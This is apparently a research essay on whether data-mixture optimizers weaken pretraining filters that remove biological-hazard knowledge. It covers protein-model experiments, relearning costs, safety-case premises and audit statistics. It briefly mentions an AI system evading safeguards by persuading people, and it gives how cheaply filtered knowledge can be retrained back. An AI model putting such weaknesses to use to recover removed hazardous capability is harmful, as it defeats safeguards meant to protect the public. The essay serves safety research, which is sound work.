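Models can learn from such fragments. In 2019, Radford and his colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on English pages that occasionally contained a sentence of French, and it could then produce basic French.

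Biology documents that pass a medicine filter can still contain clinical sentences. If an optimizer triples the weight of biology, it also triples the weight of those sentences. If the medical capability then returns, a developer might attribute it to the biology when the clinical sentences caused it. The remedy depends on the cause, since a finer filter would solve the problem if the clinical sentences were responsible but not if the biology itself was.

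The researchers also measured how classifier errors affect filtering. They flipped labels at random, so that the filter kept some medical tokens and removed some harmless ones, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered data. Their best classifier's labels already differed from the reference labels on 11% of tokens. A small increase above that rate made filtering much less effective, and further increases did progressively less additional harm.

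That pattern is a problem for a developer who changes the mixture after filtering. Raising a domain's weight multiplies the missed tokens the model trains on, so it should have much the same effect as using a worse classifier. If the filter was already good, the change falls in the range where extra misses did the most damage. The comparison is only approximate, because random flips spread errors evenly and also delete useful text, whereas an optimizer raises the weight of particular domains.

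*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found an even stronger effect. The researchers tried to keep virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp programming out of models with 800 million parameters, but they left half the training data unlabelled, and the filter let that half through. On these subjects, the filtered models did as well on average as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through its training.

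A lower threshold can compensate for a poor classifier. When Rathi and Radford filtered more aggressively, they removed nearly all the medical text and still left enough other text for larger models to learn from. But the stricter filters also made the models worse at everything else for a given amount of compute. Developers short of text may not accept that loss. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which concerns quality filters, finds that using no filter at all can be best for language models.

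The medical team found that better classifiers made better filters when each was set to remove 20% of tokens, whereas in Anthropic's experiment the classifier with the best test score added no benefit. The difference may be because the medical team tested its classifiers on documents from the corpus they would filter. Filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training, so careful filtering of the annealing data can't make up for poor filtering earlier.

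### Whether the trend continues in larger models

Roland and colleagues extended the comparison to models with 5 billion parameters. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects kept widening, and performance on the remaining text hardly changed. They suggest that a small model's progress on any subject comes mostly from learning how language works, which it can learn from other text. A larger model has already learned that, so more of its further progress requires text on the subject itself.

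If the researchers are right, neighbouring text should matter less as models grow. But in their scaling runs they kept virology and removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, so the runs don't show whether biology text can make up for missing virology text at 5 billion parameters. They also trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

Rathi and Radford say the trend might reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous subject from the few samples the filter misses, or from examples it finds with a search tool. Their largest model is far too small to test this.

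### Viral proteins and their lookalikes

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. During training, the developer hides some positions in each sequence, and the model learns to fill them in. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models, of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on a public database of about 50 million sequences from which they had removed viral proteins. Four filters, each wider than the last, removed:

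- proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the database)
- proteins from viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms (0.26%)
- all viral proteins (0.88%)
- all viral proteins and any other sequence closely resembling one (4.8%)

The lookalikes that the widest filter removes are non-viral proteins at least 30% identical to a viral protein over most of their length, which makes them the protein equivalent of near-miss documents. Comparing the two widest filters therefore shows what near misses contribute when the filtered subject itself is gone, which the medical experiment could not show.

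The table shows how much the loss on viral proteins rose, in nats (the unit of the training loss). The last column shows the share of the full rise that keeping the lookalikes prevented.

| Parameters | Rise with viral proteins removed | Further rise with lookalikes removed | Share prevented by lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.0005 | too small to measure |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.0007 | too small to measure |
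| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 | 14% |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 | 22% |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 | 33% |

Filtering viral proteins hurt larger models more, as in the language experiments, but larger models also benefited more from the lookalikes, both in absolute terms and as a share of the loss filtering would otherwise have caused. So neighbouring data can still help even as the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens. This is the best evidence so far that an optimizer could partly restore a capability by favouring lookalikes, though here they kept their natural share of the data and most of the loss remained.

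When only viral proteins were removed, retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the rise at 3 billion parameters. Animal genomes carry many old retroviral genes, and a database that labels proteins by organism would list these as animal proteins. Some of the lookalikes may therefore effectively be viral proteins that the filter missed. The team also trained only one model per setting.

More distant relatives helped much less. When the filter removed only some families of viruses, the models' performance on the other families hardly changed, so training on one family seems to help little with another. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but raised the loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. An optimizer's ability to restore a capability may therefore depend on whether its domains are narrow enough to pick out the closest relatives.

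### Recovery from permitted data and from removed data

Loss is only a rough guide to capability, so Maiwald and colleagues also tested how well the models predict the effects of mutations. They scored each model by the rank correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with all viral proteins filtered out. Over a third of the improvement therefore remained without any viral training data. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models kept nearly all of the improvement.

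In another test, the team took the 3-billion-parameter model trained with the widest filter and trained it further on laboratory measurements from non-viral proteins. All of this data was permitted, as an optimizer's extra biology would be. The training closed 63% of the filtered model's original gap to the unfiltered one on viral proteins, but only 33% on a separate set of viral measurements. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. A developer who tracks only the gap between the two models could miss most of the filtered model's improvement.

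Training on the removed sequences reversed the filter's effect completely or almost completely. The researchers estimate that this took less than $80 of computing for a model with 3 billion parameters. The cost rose steeply with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. The estimate excludes the cost of finding the sequences, most of which are public. They also estimate that one retraining run in Deep Ignorance cost about $50, again assuming that suitable text was already available.

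The medical filters varied a good deal in how hard they were to undo. At 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford needed about 1.5 times as many tokens to undo document removal as to undo an unlearning method, and about 13 times as many to undo token removal. The passages that document removal leaves behind may have made relearning easier.

### How far proteins resemble text

Protein models and language models both learn to predict hidden tokens from context, and both train on data in which some items are closely related, so it is reasonable to expect some similar patterns. But a biology textbook can describe a general principle from which a reader can derive a case the book never mentions, and protein sequences contain no such explanations. Neighbouring text could therefore restore more of a removed capability than neighbouring sequences did.

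Protein data is also easier to filter than text, because each sequence comes with a recorded organism and can't include a stray paragraph about something else. Text has no such labels, so in practice a filtered corpus contains both passages the filter should have removed and passages on closely related topics.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) review several experiments in which researchers removed something from a small language model's training data and checked whether the model learned it anyway. The results suggest that this depends on the kind of knowledge removed. Misra and Mahowald removed an unusual construction, as in "a beautiful five days", and models still learned it from related phrases. Oba and colleagues found that models learned invented words from direct examples but not from indirect ones. Facts about particular people and places are mostly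 hard to learn once the mentions are gone, although models sometimes get a fact right without having seen it stated, perhaps by guessing the most common answer or by carrying it over from related facts.

Larger models do make guesses of this kind. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) tested eleven models of 2 to 27 billion parameters on inferences that training text rarely spells out and that aren't always true, such as guessing that a person is a native French speaker from other facts about her. The models could recall some facts that they couldn't use to make new inferences. Facts supported new inferences better when a simple linear calculation could extract them from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning.

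Guessing someone's native language means picking a likely default, but weapons-relevant knowledge includes details for which the likely default is wrong, and a model may have no way to learn those details without the right documents. Weapons-relevant knowledge also includes general methods and troubleshooting, which ordinary biology teaches. Near-miss text could plausibly restore much of this general knowledge but few of those details, and an exam made up mostly of factual questions would tend to miss the recovery.

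The medical result is reassuring within the conditions tested, since keeping biology text at its ordinary share did not restore medical capability in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The protein result points the other way, because data closely related to what was removed restored more of the lost capability at each larger model size. The protein study compared keeping this related data with removing it, but neither study raised the share of related data above its natural level or used an optimizer to select the most useful related examples.

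## How to argue that a learned mixture kept the filter's intent

No published experiment has measured what a mixture optimizer does to a capability that a filter removed, so a developer who wants to release a model trained with both has to argue from partial evidence. Companies in nuclear power and aviation make similar arguments in safety cases, which lay out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, recommend that developers of the most capable AI systems write them too.

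In a safety case, the developer states the objectives, argues that the system meets them, supplies evidence, and defines the scope in which the argument holds. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. The main claim has to be about an outcome. "We filtered the corpus with a classifier that has 98% recall" describes a process, so it can only serve as evidence. Scope matters because a safety case written for one data mixture doesn't automatically cover the next.

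### Inability arguments and a critique

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe (inability), that safeguards would stop it (control), that it would behave well even though it could do harm (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers vouch for it (deference). An inability argument must hold even if the developer publishes the weights and removes every restriction.

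To make one, a red team (people who look for ways to misuse the system) works out how someone could cause the harm and designs harmless proxy tasks that require the same abilities. The developer then defends five claims:

1. A model that fails the proxy tasks could not carry out the red team's plans.
2. The model fails the tasks even after fine-tuning on worked examples.
3. Fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
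4. The model will still fail after people modify it or it learns more.
5. The red team is about as good at finding dangerous plans as real attackers are.

Clymer and colleagues classify the filtering of training data as a control argument, although a filter changes the model itself and not its surroundings. They rate its maximum strength as weak to moderate and conclude that developers must combine it with other arguments. Their reason is that an AI system trying to evade safeguards can do so without specialized knowledge, for example by persuading people to help it. Filtering should count for more against misuse, because a person who wants help with a biological weapon does need such knowledge.

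Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks in detail. The team came from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). They break the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into specific scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. They then choose proxy tasks for each scenario and evaluations for each task. Whenever a test stands in for a real ability, the developer must separately argue that it is a good substitute. The template also lists "defeaters", specific reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. One is that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly on.

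Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that safety cases for AI rely too heavily on tests of finished models. They say aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and test flights are only one step. They want safety cases to cover a system's whole life, including any changes to pretraining that limit CBRN capabilities. But their own short CBRN example discusses the data only briefly. They attribute the capability to pretraining data, say the corpus is too large for a developer to remove the problem completely, and turn to methods that train the model to refuse.

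### "It never saw this" and "it cannot do this"

A developer who filters data can offer some of the evidence that Feakins and colleagues find missing. The developer can argue from the data that the model never saw the material that teaches a capability, or from tests that the model fails tasks that require it. Tests can mislead if the evaluators chose the wrong tasks or failed to elicit the model's full capability. The argument from data can fail if the filter missed documents or the model inferred the missing subject from the remaining data.

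An argument based only on tests may also not depend on the filter at all. Clymer and colleagues give an example of a proxy task with a threshold of 50% accuracy on questions related to bioweapons. If a developer applied that threshold to Deep Ignorance's robust biology questions, the filtered models (about 35%) would count as safe, but so would the unfiltered one (43%).

Suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of a model trained on a trillion tokens. It filtered the corpus for biological hazards, divided the rest into 20 domains, and ran an optimizer that raised the weight of science to improve exam scores. To argue that the filter's intent survived, it needs these premises:

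1. It has stated the intent as an absent capability.
2. It knows the filter's miss rate in every domain.
3. The learned mixture keeps hazard exposure below a limit.
4. The text that remains does not teach the capability.
5. Tests of the finished model, including fine-tuning, agree.

### Stating the intent

A usable statement of the filter's intent specifies an attacker, a harm and an amount of further training. An example might be that someone with a biology degree can't get more help towards a biological weapon from the model than from a search engine, even after training the model on another 10 million tokens of related text (the figure is invented). "We removed documents about biological weapons" is inadequate because it stays true whatever the optimizer does afterwards.

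The budget is needed because an attacker with enough text could teach the model almost anything. Roland and colleagues gave their simulated attackers about half a million tokens per subject, and expect that with far more, even filtered models would recover some of the missing knowledge. A published model therefore probably can't meet Clymer and colleagues' strict version of inability if the removed text is easy to find. The developer can still defend the narrower claim about what its own model adds.

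### How many documents to label

To estimate a miss rate, the developer draws random documents that passed the filter and labels them with a slower, more accurate method. Suppose it labels n documents and finds no hazard. If the true rate is r, the chance of this happening is

(1 − r)ⁿ

Setting this to 0.05 gives r ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The developer can then say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the developer needs to check about 300,000 documents and find none that are hazardous. If it finds one, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and it needs to check about 470,000 documents to show the same rate.

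Labellers also miss some hazardous documents. If a labeller catches a share s of them, the bound becomes 3/(sn), so one that catches 80% needs to check 375,000 documents. With 20 domains and a 5% chance of error in each, at least one bound could easily be wrong. Being 95% confident in all 20 at once requires a bound of about 6/n for each domain, or 600,000 documents per domain and 12 million in total. With the 80% labeller, the total rises to 15 million.

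One shortcut is to label mostly documents that scored just under the filter's threshold, where misses should be most common. This finds more misses for the same effort. But the low-scoring documents still need a large sample, because they contain the misses that nobody expected.

Estimating s is harder. The developer can plant known hazardous documents in the sample and count how many the labeller catches, but people tend to plant documents like those the filter was designed to find. If the filter and the labeller both overlook plain-language explanations, a sample of any size will appear free of hazardous documents. Specialists could search the corpus for such cases, which wouldn't give an error rate but can reveal a kind of document that both miss.

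### Keeping exposure below a limit

The limit itself needs a justification, and a method used by Shilov and colleagues could supply one. They trained ordinary small models with increasing amounts of Spanish text and measured how well each predicted Spanish, which gave them a curve of knowledge gained against tokens seen. A developer could plot the same kind of curve for a harmless subject such as medicine and set the limit at a token count where the model has learned almost nothing about that subject.

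The limit should probably be a number of tokens instead of a share of the data. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data. That research found that the number of documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. Learning a technical subject may not follow the same rule, but even a rate of 1 in 100,000 allows 10 million hazardous tokens in a run of one trillion and 100 million in a run of ten trillion.

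The simplest way to stay under a limit is to cap how far the optimizer can raise any domain. Let vᵢ be domain i's share of the filtered corpus, and require wᵢ ≤ c·vᵢ for every domain. Then

T · Σ wᵢrᵢ ≤ c · T · Σ vᵢrᵢ

so reweighting can raise exposure at most c times. This holds whatever the miss rates are, even if the developer has never measured them. In the two-domain case invented earlier, a cap of 4 would have allowed science to rise from 0.05 to 0.20, and exposure grew about 3.5 times.

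A quality classifier then doubled the selection of missed documents in that case, and exposure reached 6.9 times its starting level without breaking the cap. The cap applies to domains, so it doesn't limit selection lift, but a cap on each document would. If no document appears more than m times as often as it would under random sampling from the corpus, total exposure can't grow by more than a factor of m, however the developer weights and selects. But this rules out a lot of ordinary practice. For example, a developer who keeps the best tenth of a corpus and trains for the same number of tokens shows each of those documents ten times as often.

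If the developer does know the miss rates, it can add a limit to the search itself:

Σ wᵢrᵢ ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest acceptable share of hazardous tokens. This limit is easy to impose with RegMix, which scores a million random mixtures and averages the best hundred. The developer discards the mixtures that exceed the limit before averaging, and the average of the remaining mixtures will also stay within it. Like the cap on domains, this limit does not account for selection lift.

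The search uses estimated miss rates, so it favours domains whose rates are underestimated. Suppose ten science domains are equally useful and all have a true miss rate of 1 in 10,000. If the developer labels 20,000 documents from each, it should find about two hazards per domain. The chance of finding none is 13.5% in any one domain and 77% in at least one of the ten. The search would use a miss rate of zero for such a domain. If it gives that domain 40% of the mixture and the limit is 1 in 50,000, the domain alone contributes twice the permitted share of hazards.

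Using upper bounds instead of estimates mostly fixes this. When ten domains are bounded at once, a clean sample of 20,000 documents from one domain gives a bound of about 5.3/20,000, or 1 in 3,800. The search could then give that domain at most about 8% of the mixture, and the developer would have to label more documents to raise that limit. But upper bounds correct only for chance. If the labeller tends to miss hazardous content in one kind of text, domains full of that text will look clean in every sample, and the search will give them more weight.

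A constrained search also helps show that the chosen limit is reasonable. Feakins and colleagues point to the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which an organisation keeps reducing a risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the gain. The developer can rerun the search with tighter limits and plot exam scores against exposure. If halving exposure lowers the exam score by only a tenth of a point, the looser limit would be hard to defend.

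### What correctly passed text can teach

The fourth premise is the weakest because the first three rely only on counts of hazardous tokens. Near-miss documents add nothing to those counts, so the mixture could satisfy the first three premises while tripling the amount of technical biology closely related to the hazard.

There is some evidence for it, including the refilling experiment in Deep Ignorance. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring its biology to the level of an unfiltered model took about 85 million biology tokens of further training. It took 92 million when they had also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science, so the neighbouring subjects made only a small difference. The protein experiments are less encouraging, because in them the value of close relatives grew with model size.

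A developer can at least report how far its training run is from the conditions that researchers have tested. Many filters flag documents in a first stage and clear some of them in a second, and the cleared documents are a rough sample of near misses. The developer can count how often the model trains on these documents under the default mixture and under the learned one. Deep Ignorance roughly doubled their share of the training data, and only for the last 50 billion of 550 billion tokens. If the learned mixture raises that share sixfold for a whole training run, the developer is extrapolating and should say so.

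### Tests with fine-tuning

The last premise relies on the argument from tests. Clymer and colleagues treat fine-tuning on worked examples as the best available way to bring out a hidden ability, but they list several ways it can fail. For instance, there may be too few examples, or the model may be able to solve the task by a method the examples don't use. Goemans and colleagues add that a well-resourced attacker, such as a state, may have better training data than the evaluators, so they set the threshold conservatively. Clymer and colleagues also want a margin of safety, meaning that the model fails even much easier versions of the task.

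Fine-tuning a filtered model on relevant text also teaches it the subject, so a model that passes the test after 50 million tokens may have known the subject all along or may have just learned it. The developer should therefore compare how much fine-tuning two filtered models need to pass, one trained on the default mixture and one on the learned mixture. For each model, it could follow Glarou and Jaggi by trying different learning rates and schedules and recording the fewest tokens needed under any of them. If the model trained on the learned mixture needs far fewer tokens, the optimizer has weakened the filter. The developer should also test both models with text on the hazardous subject in the prompt, since filtering protects poorly against that.

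Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false, and suggest that later work assign probabilities. If a reviewer is 90% confident in each of the first four premises and treats them as independent, the argument from data holds with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Suppose the tests have a 70% chance of being sound if the developer stated the intent correctly. Both arguments fail if the developer misstated the intent, which is the first premise, so the chance that at least one of them works is 0.9 × (1 − 0.27 × 0.3), or about 83%.

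### Why small proxy models can't settle the question

The optimizer's proxy models are usually too small to test for hazardous knowledge, so they can't be used this way to reject bad mixtures before the full run. They usually have tens of millions of parameters, and Shilov and colleagues judged even their 254-million-parameter model too small to give meaningful results on WMDP. A model that size would score near chance whatever data it was trained on, so a low score wouldn't show whether the mixture was clean or contaminated.

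Glarou and Jaggi use loss on the text of the correct answer because it is more sensitive. A developer could also fit a regression to this loss and add the result to the search as another limit. But Roland and colleagues' scaling runs suggest that small models respond only weakly to what a filter removes. Liu and colleagues used loss on web pages to test whether mixtures keep their ranking in larger models, and the ranking may not hold for specialist knowledge.

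If a mixture makes even a tiny proxy model better at predicting hazardous answers, the developer should take that as a warning, but learns very little if the proxy doesn't improve. Training models at several larger sizes would give a trend to extrapolate, though the finished model still needs its own tests.

### Remedies

The developer could filter again after selection. The same filter at the same threshold would remove nothing, since every document in the mixture has already passed it, unless the developer has since rewritten or generated text. But there is less text to scan after selection. Wettig and colleagues' quality classifiers reduced 200 billion tokens to 30 billion, so a second classifier could use more than six times as much compute per token within the same budget. How much it helps depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. If it catches 80% of the remaining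 hazardous content, exposure falls to a fifth, but a second classifier can also add nothing, as happened with Anthropic's two-step filter.

The second and third premises are much easier to defend if the developer audits the sampled stream instead of the pool, although this audit removes no documents. The developer picks random positions in the sequence of tokens that the model will train on and labels the documents found there. The share of hazardous documents in this sample already reflects the mixture weights, the selection lift and any repetition, so the developer doesn't need to measure them separately. If about 300,000 sampled documents are all clean, the developer can conclude that the overall share is below 1 in 100,000, whereas auditing the 20 domains separately required 12 million. The result applies to only one mixture, so the developer has to draw a new sample after every new search,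 while rates for each domain can be reused if selection within the domains stays the same.

An easier step is to remove questions close to the hazard from the optimizer's target. A developer who tunes to MMLU could drop virology and medical genetics, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they measured general knowledge, and keep them for evaluation only. The optimizer would then get no direct reward for virology, but a coarse mixture wouldn't change much. In the earlier RegMix example, which used invented figures, 19 subjects benefit from science text. Dropping two of them would lower the best weight for science from 26.3% to about 24%, which is still nearly six times its share of the corpus. The step should help more when the domains are narrow.

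A more ambitious approach is to make dual-use knowledge separable, so that documents the filter misses do less damage. In Roland and colleagues' method, each layer of the model has a small extra module for each sensitive subject. General text trains the shared part of the model. Text labelled as virology always trains the virology module, and in their 800-million-parameter model it also updated the shared part about half the time. Deleting the module after training removes most of the virology capability. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, points out that four modules give 16 versions of the model from one training run.

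How such methods handle unlabelled text matters for mixing. Roland and colleagues left half their data unlabelled and let it train every part of the model. With the modules deleted, the model did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A filtered model matched one 85% of the way through. They think that once a module specialises in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly updates the module too. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a related method. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on data that included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but after they removed the Spanish part, it was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about one million. If that carried over to large models, an optimizer that multiplied the missed documents sevenfold would do much less harm.

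This method has two drawbacks. Near-miss documents count as general text, so they train the shared part as usual. The developer must also train on the hazardous text deliberately. Roland and colleagues sampled it three or four times as often as normal. The developer can then no longer argue that the model was never trained on the material, and its safety case depends on the deletion having worked.

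Glarou and Jaggi also use the removed documents, but after every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting the most medical of them. At one billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model's loss, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Two million tokens of medical text is still easy to collect. The method also hurt the model's performance on biology slightly more than filtering did.

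### The two-by-two experiment

To test directly whether optimizing the mixture undoes a filter, a developer needs to train four models of the same size on the same number of tokens. Two train on filtered data and two on unfiltered data, and within each pair one uses the default mixture and the other the learned one. The developer learns the mixture weights once, on the filtered corpus, and uses them for both learned-mixture models. The developer then gives all four models the same test of hazardous knowledge.

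Let F be the score of a filtered model and U the score of an unfiltered one. The interaction is

I = (F_learned − F_default) − (U_learned − U_default)

It measures how much more the learned mixture raises the score when the filter is on than when it is off. These are three invented outcomes on a test where guessing scores 25:

| Invented outcome | U, default | U, learned | F, default | F, learned | I |
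|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter holds | 36 | 42 | 26 | 26 | −6 |
| Both scores rise | 36 | 40 | 26 | 30 | 0 |
| The mixture undoes the filter | 36 | 37 | 26 | 33 | +6 |

In the last row, the filter lowers the score by 10 points under the default mixture but by only 4 under the learned one, so most of its effect is gone. In the middle row, the interaction is zero because the filter lowers the score by 10 points under both mixtures, but the filtered model scores higher under the learned mixture than under the default. The filter's intent concerns what the released model can do, so the developer has to check the filtered model's score under the learned mixture as well as the interaction.

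The first row could be misleading too, because a score of 26 is so close to guessing that it might not reflect some new knowledge. Comparing the number of fine-tuning tokens each model needs would help detect that knowledge.

A fifth model, trained on filtered data with mixture weights learned before filtering, would show whether the optimizer responds to the filter itself. If the model with weights learned after filtering scores higher, the optimizer has compensated for the missing text. If the two score the same, any damage to the filter's effect comes from the optimizer's general tendency to give science more weight.

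Noise is a serious obstacle because the interaction combines four scores. If each has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, about the same as in Deep Ignorance, the interaction has a standard error of 3 points, and even the +6 in the table would only just stand out from the noise. Training four models for each combination would halve the error but require 16 models in total. Comparing the models question by question would reduce it somewhat without extra runs.

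The experiment also requires training an unfiltered model on a mixture that favours the hazardous subject, which a careful developer may not want to do at full scale. The developer could instead remove medicine and keep biology, as Rathi and Radford did, but the result would then apply to weapons-relevant knowledge only by analogy. For biological hazards, half of the work has already been done at a moderate size. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered models with 6.9 billion parameters on a mixture they set by hand, so another team could run an optimizer on the same corpus and train a filtered and an unfiltered model on the resulting mixture.
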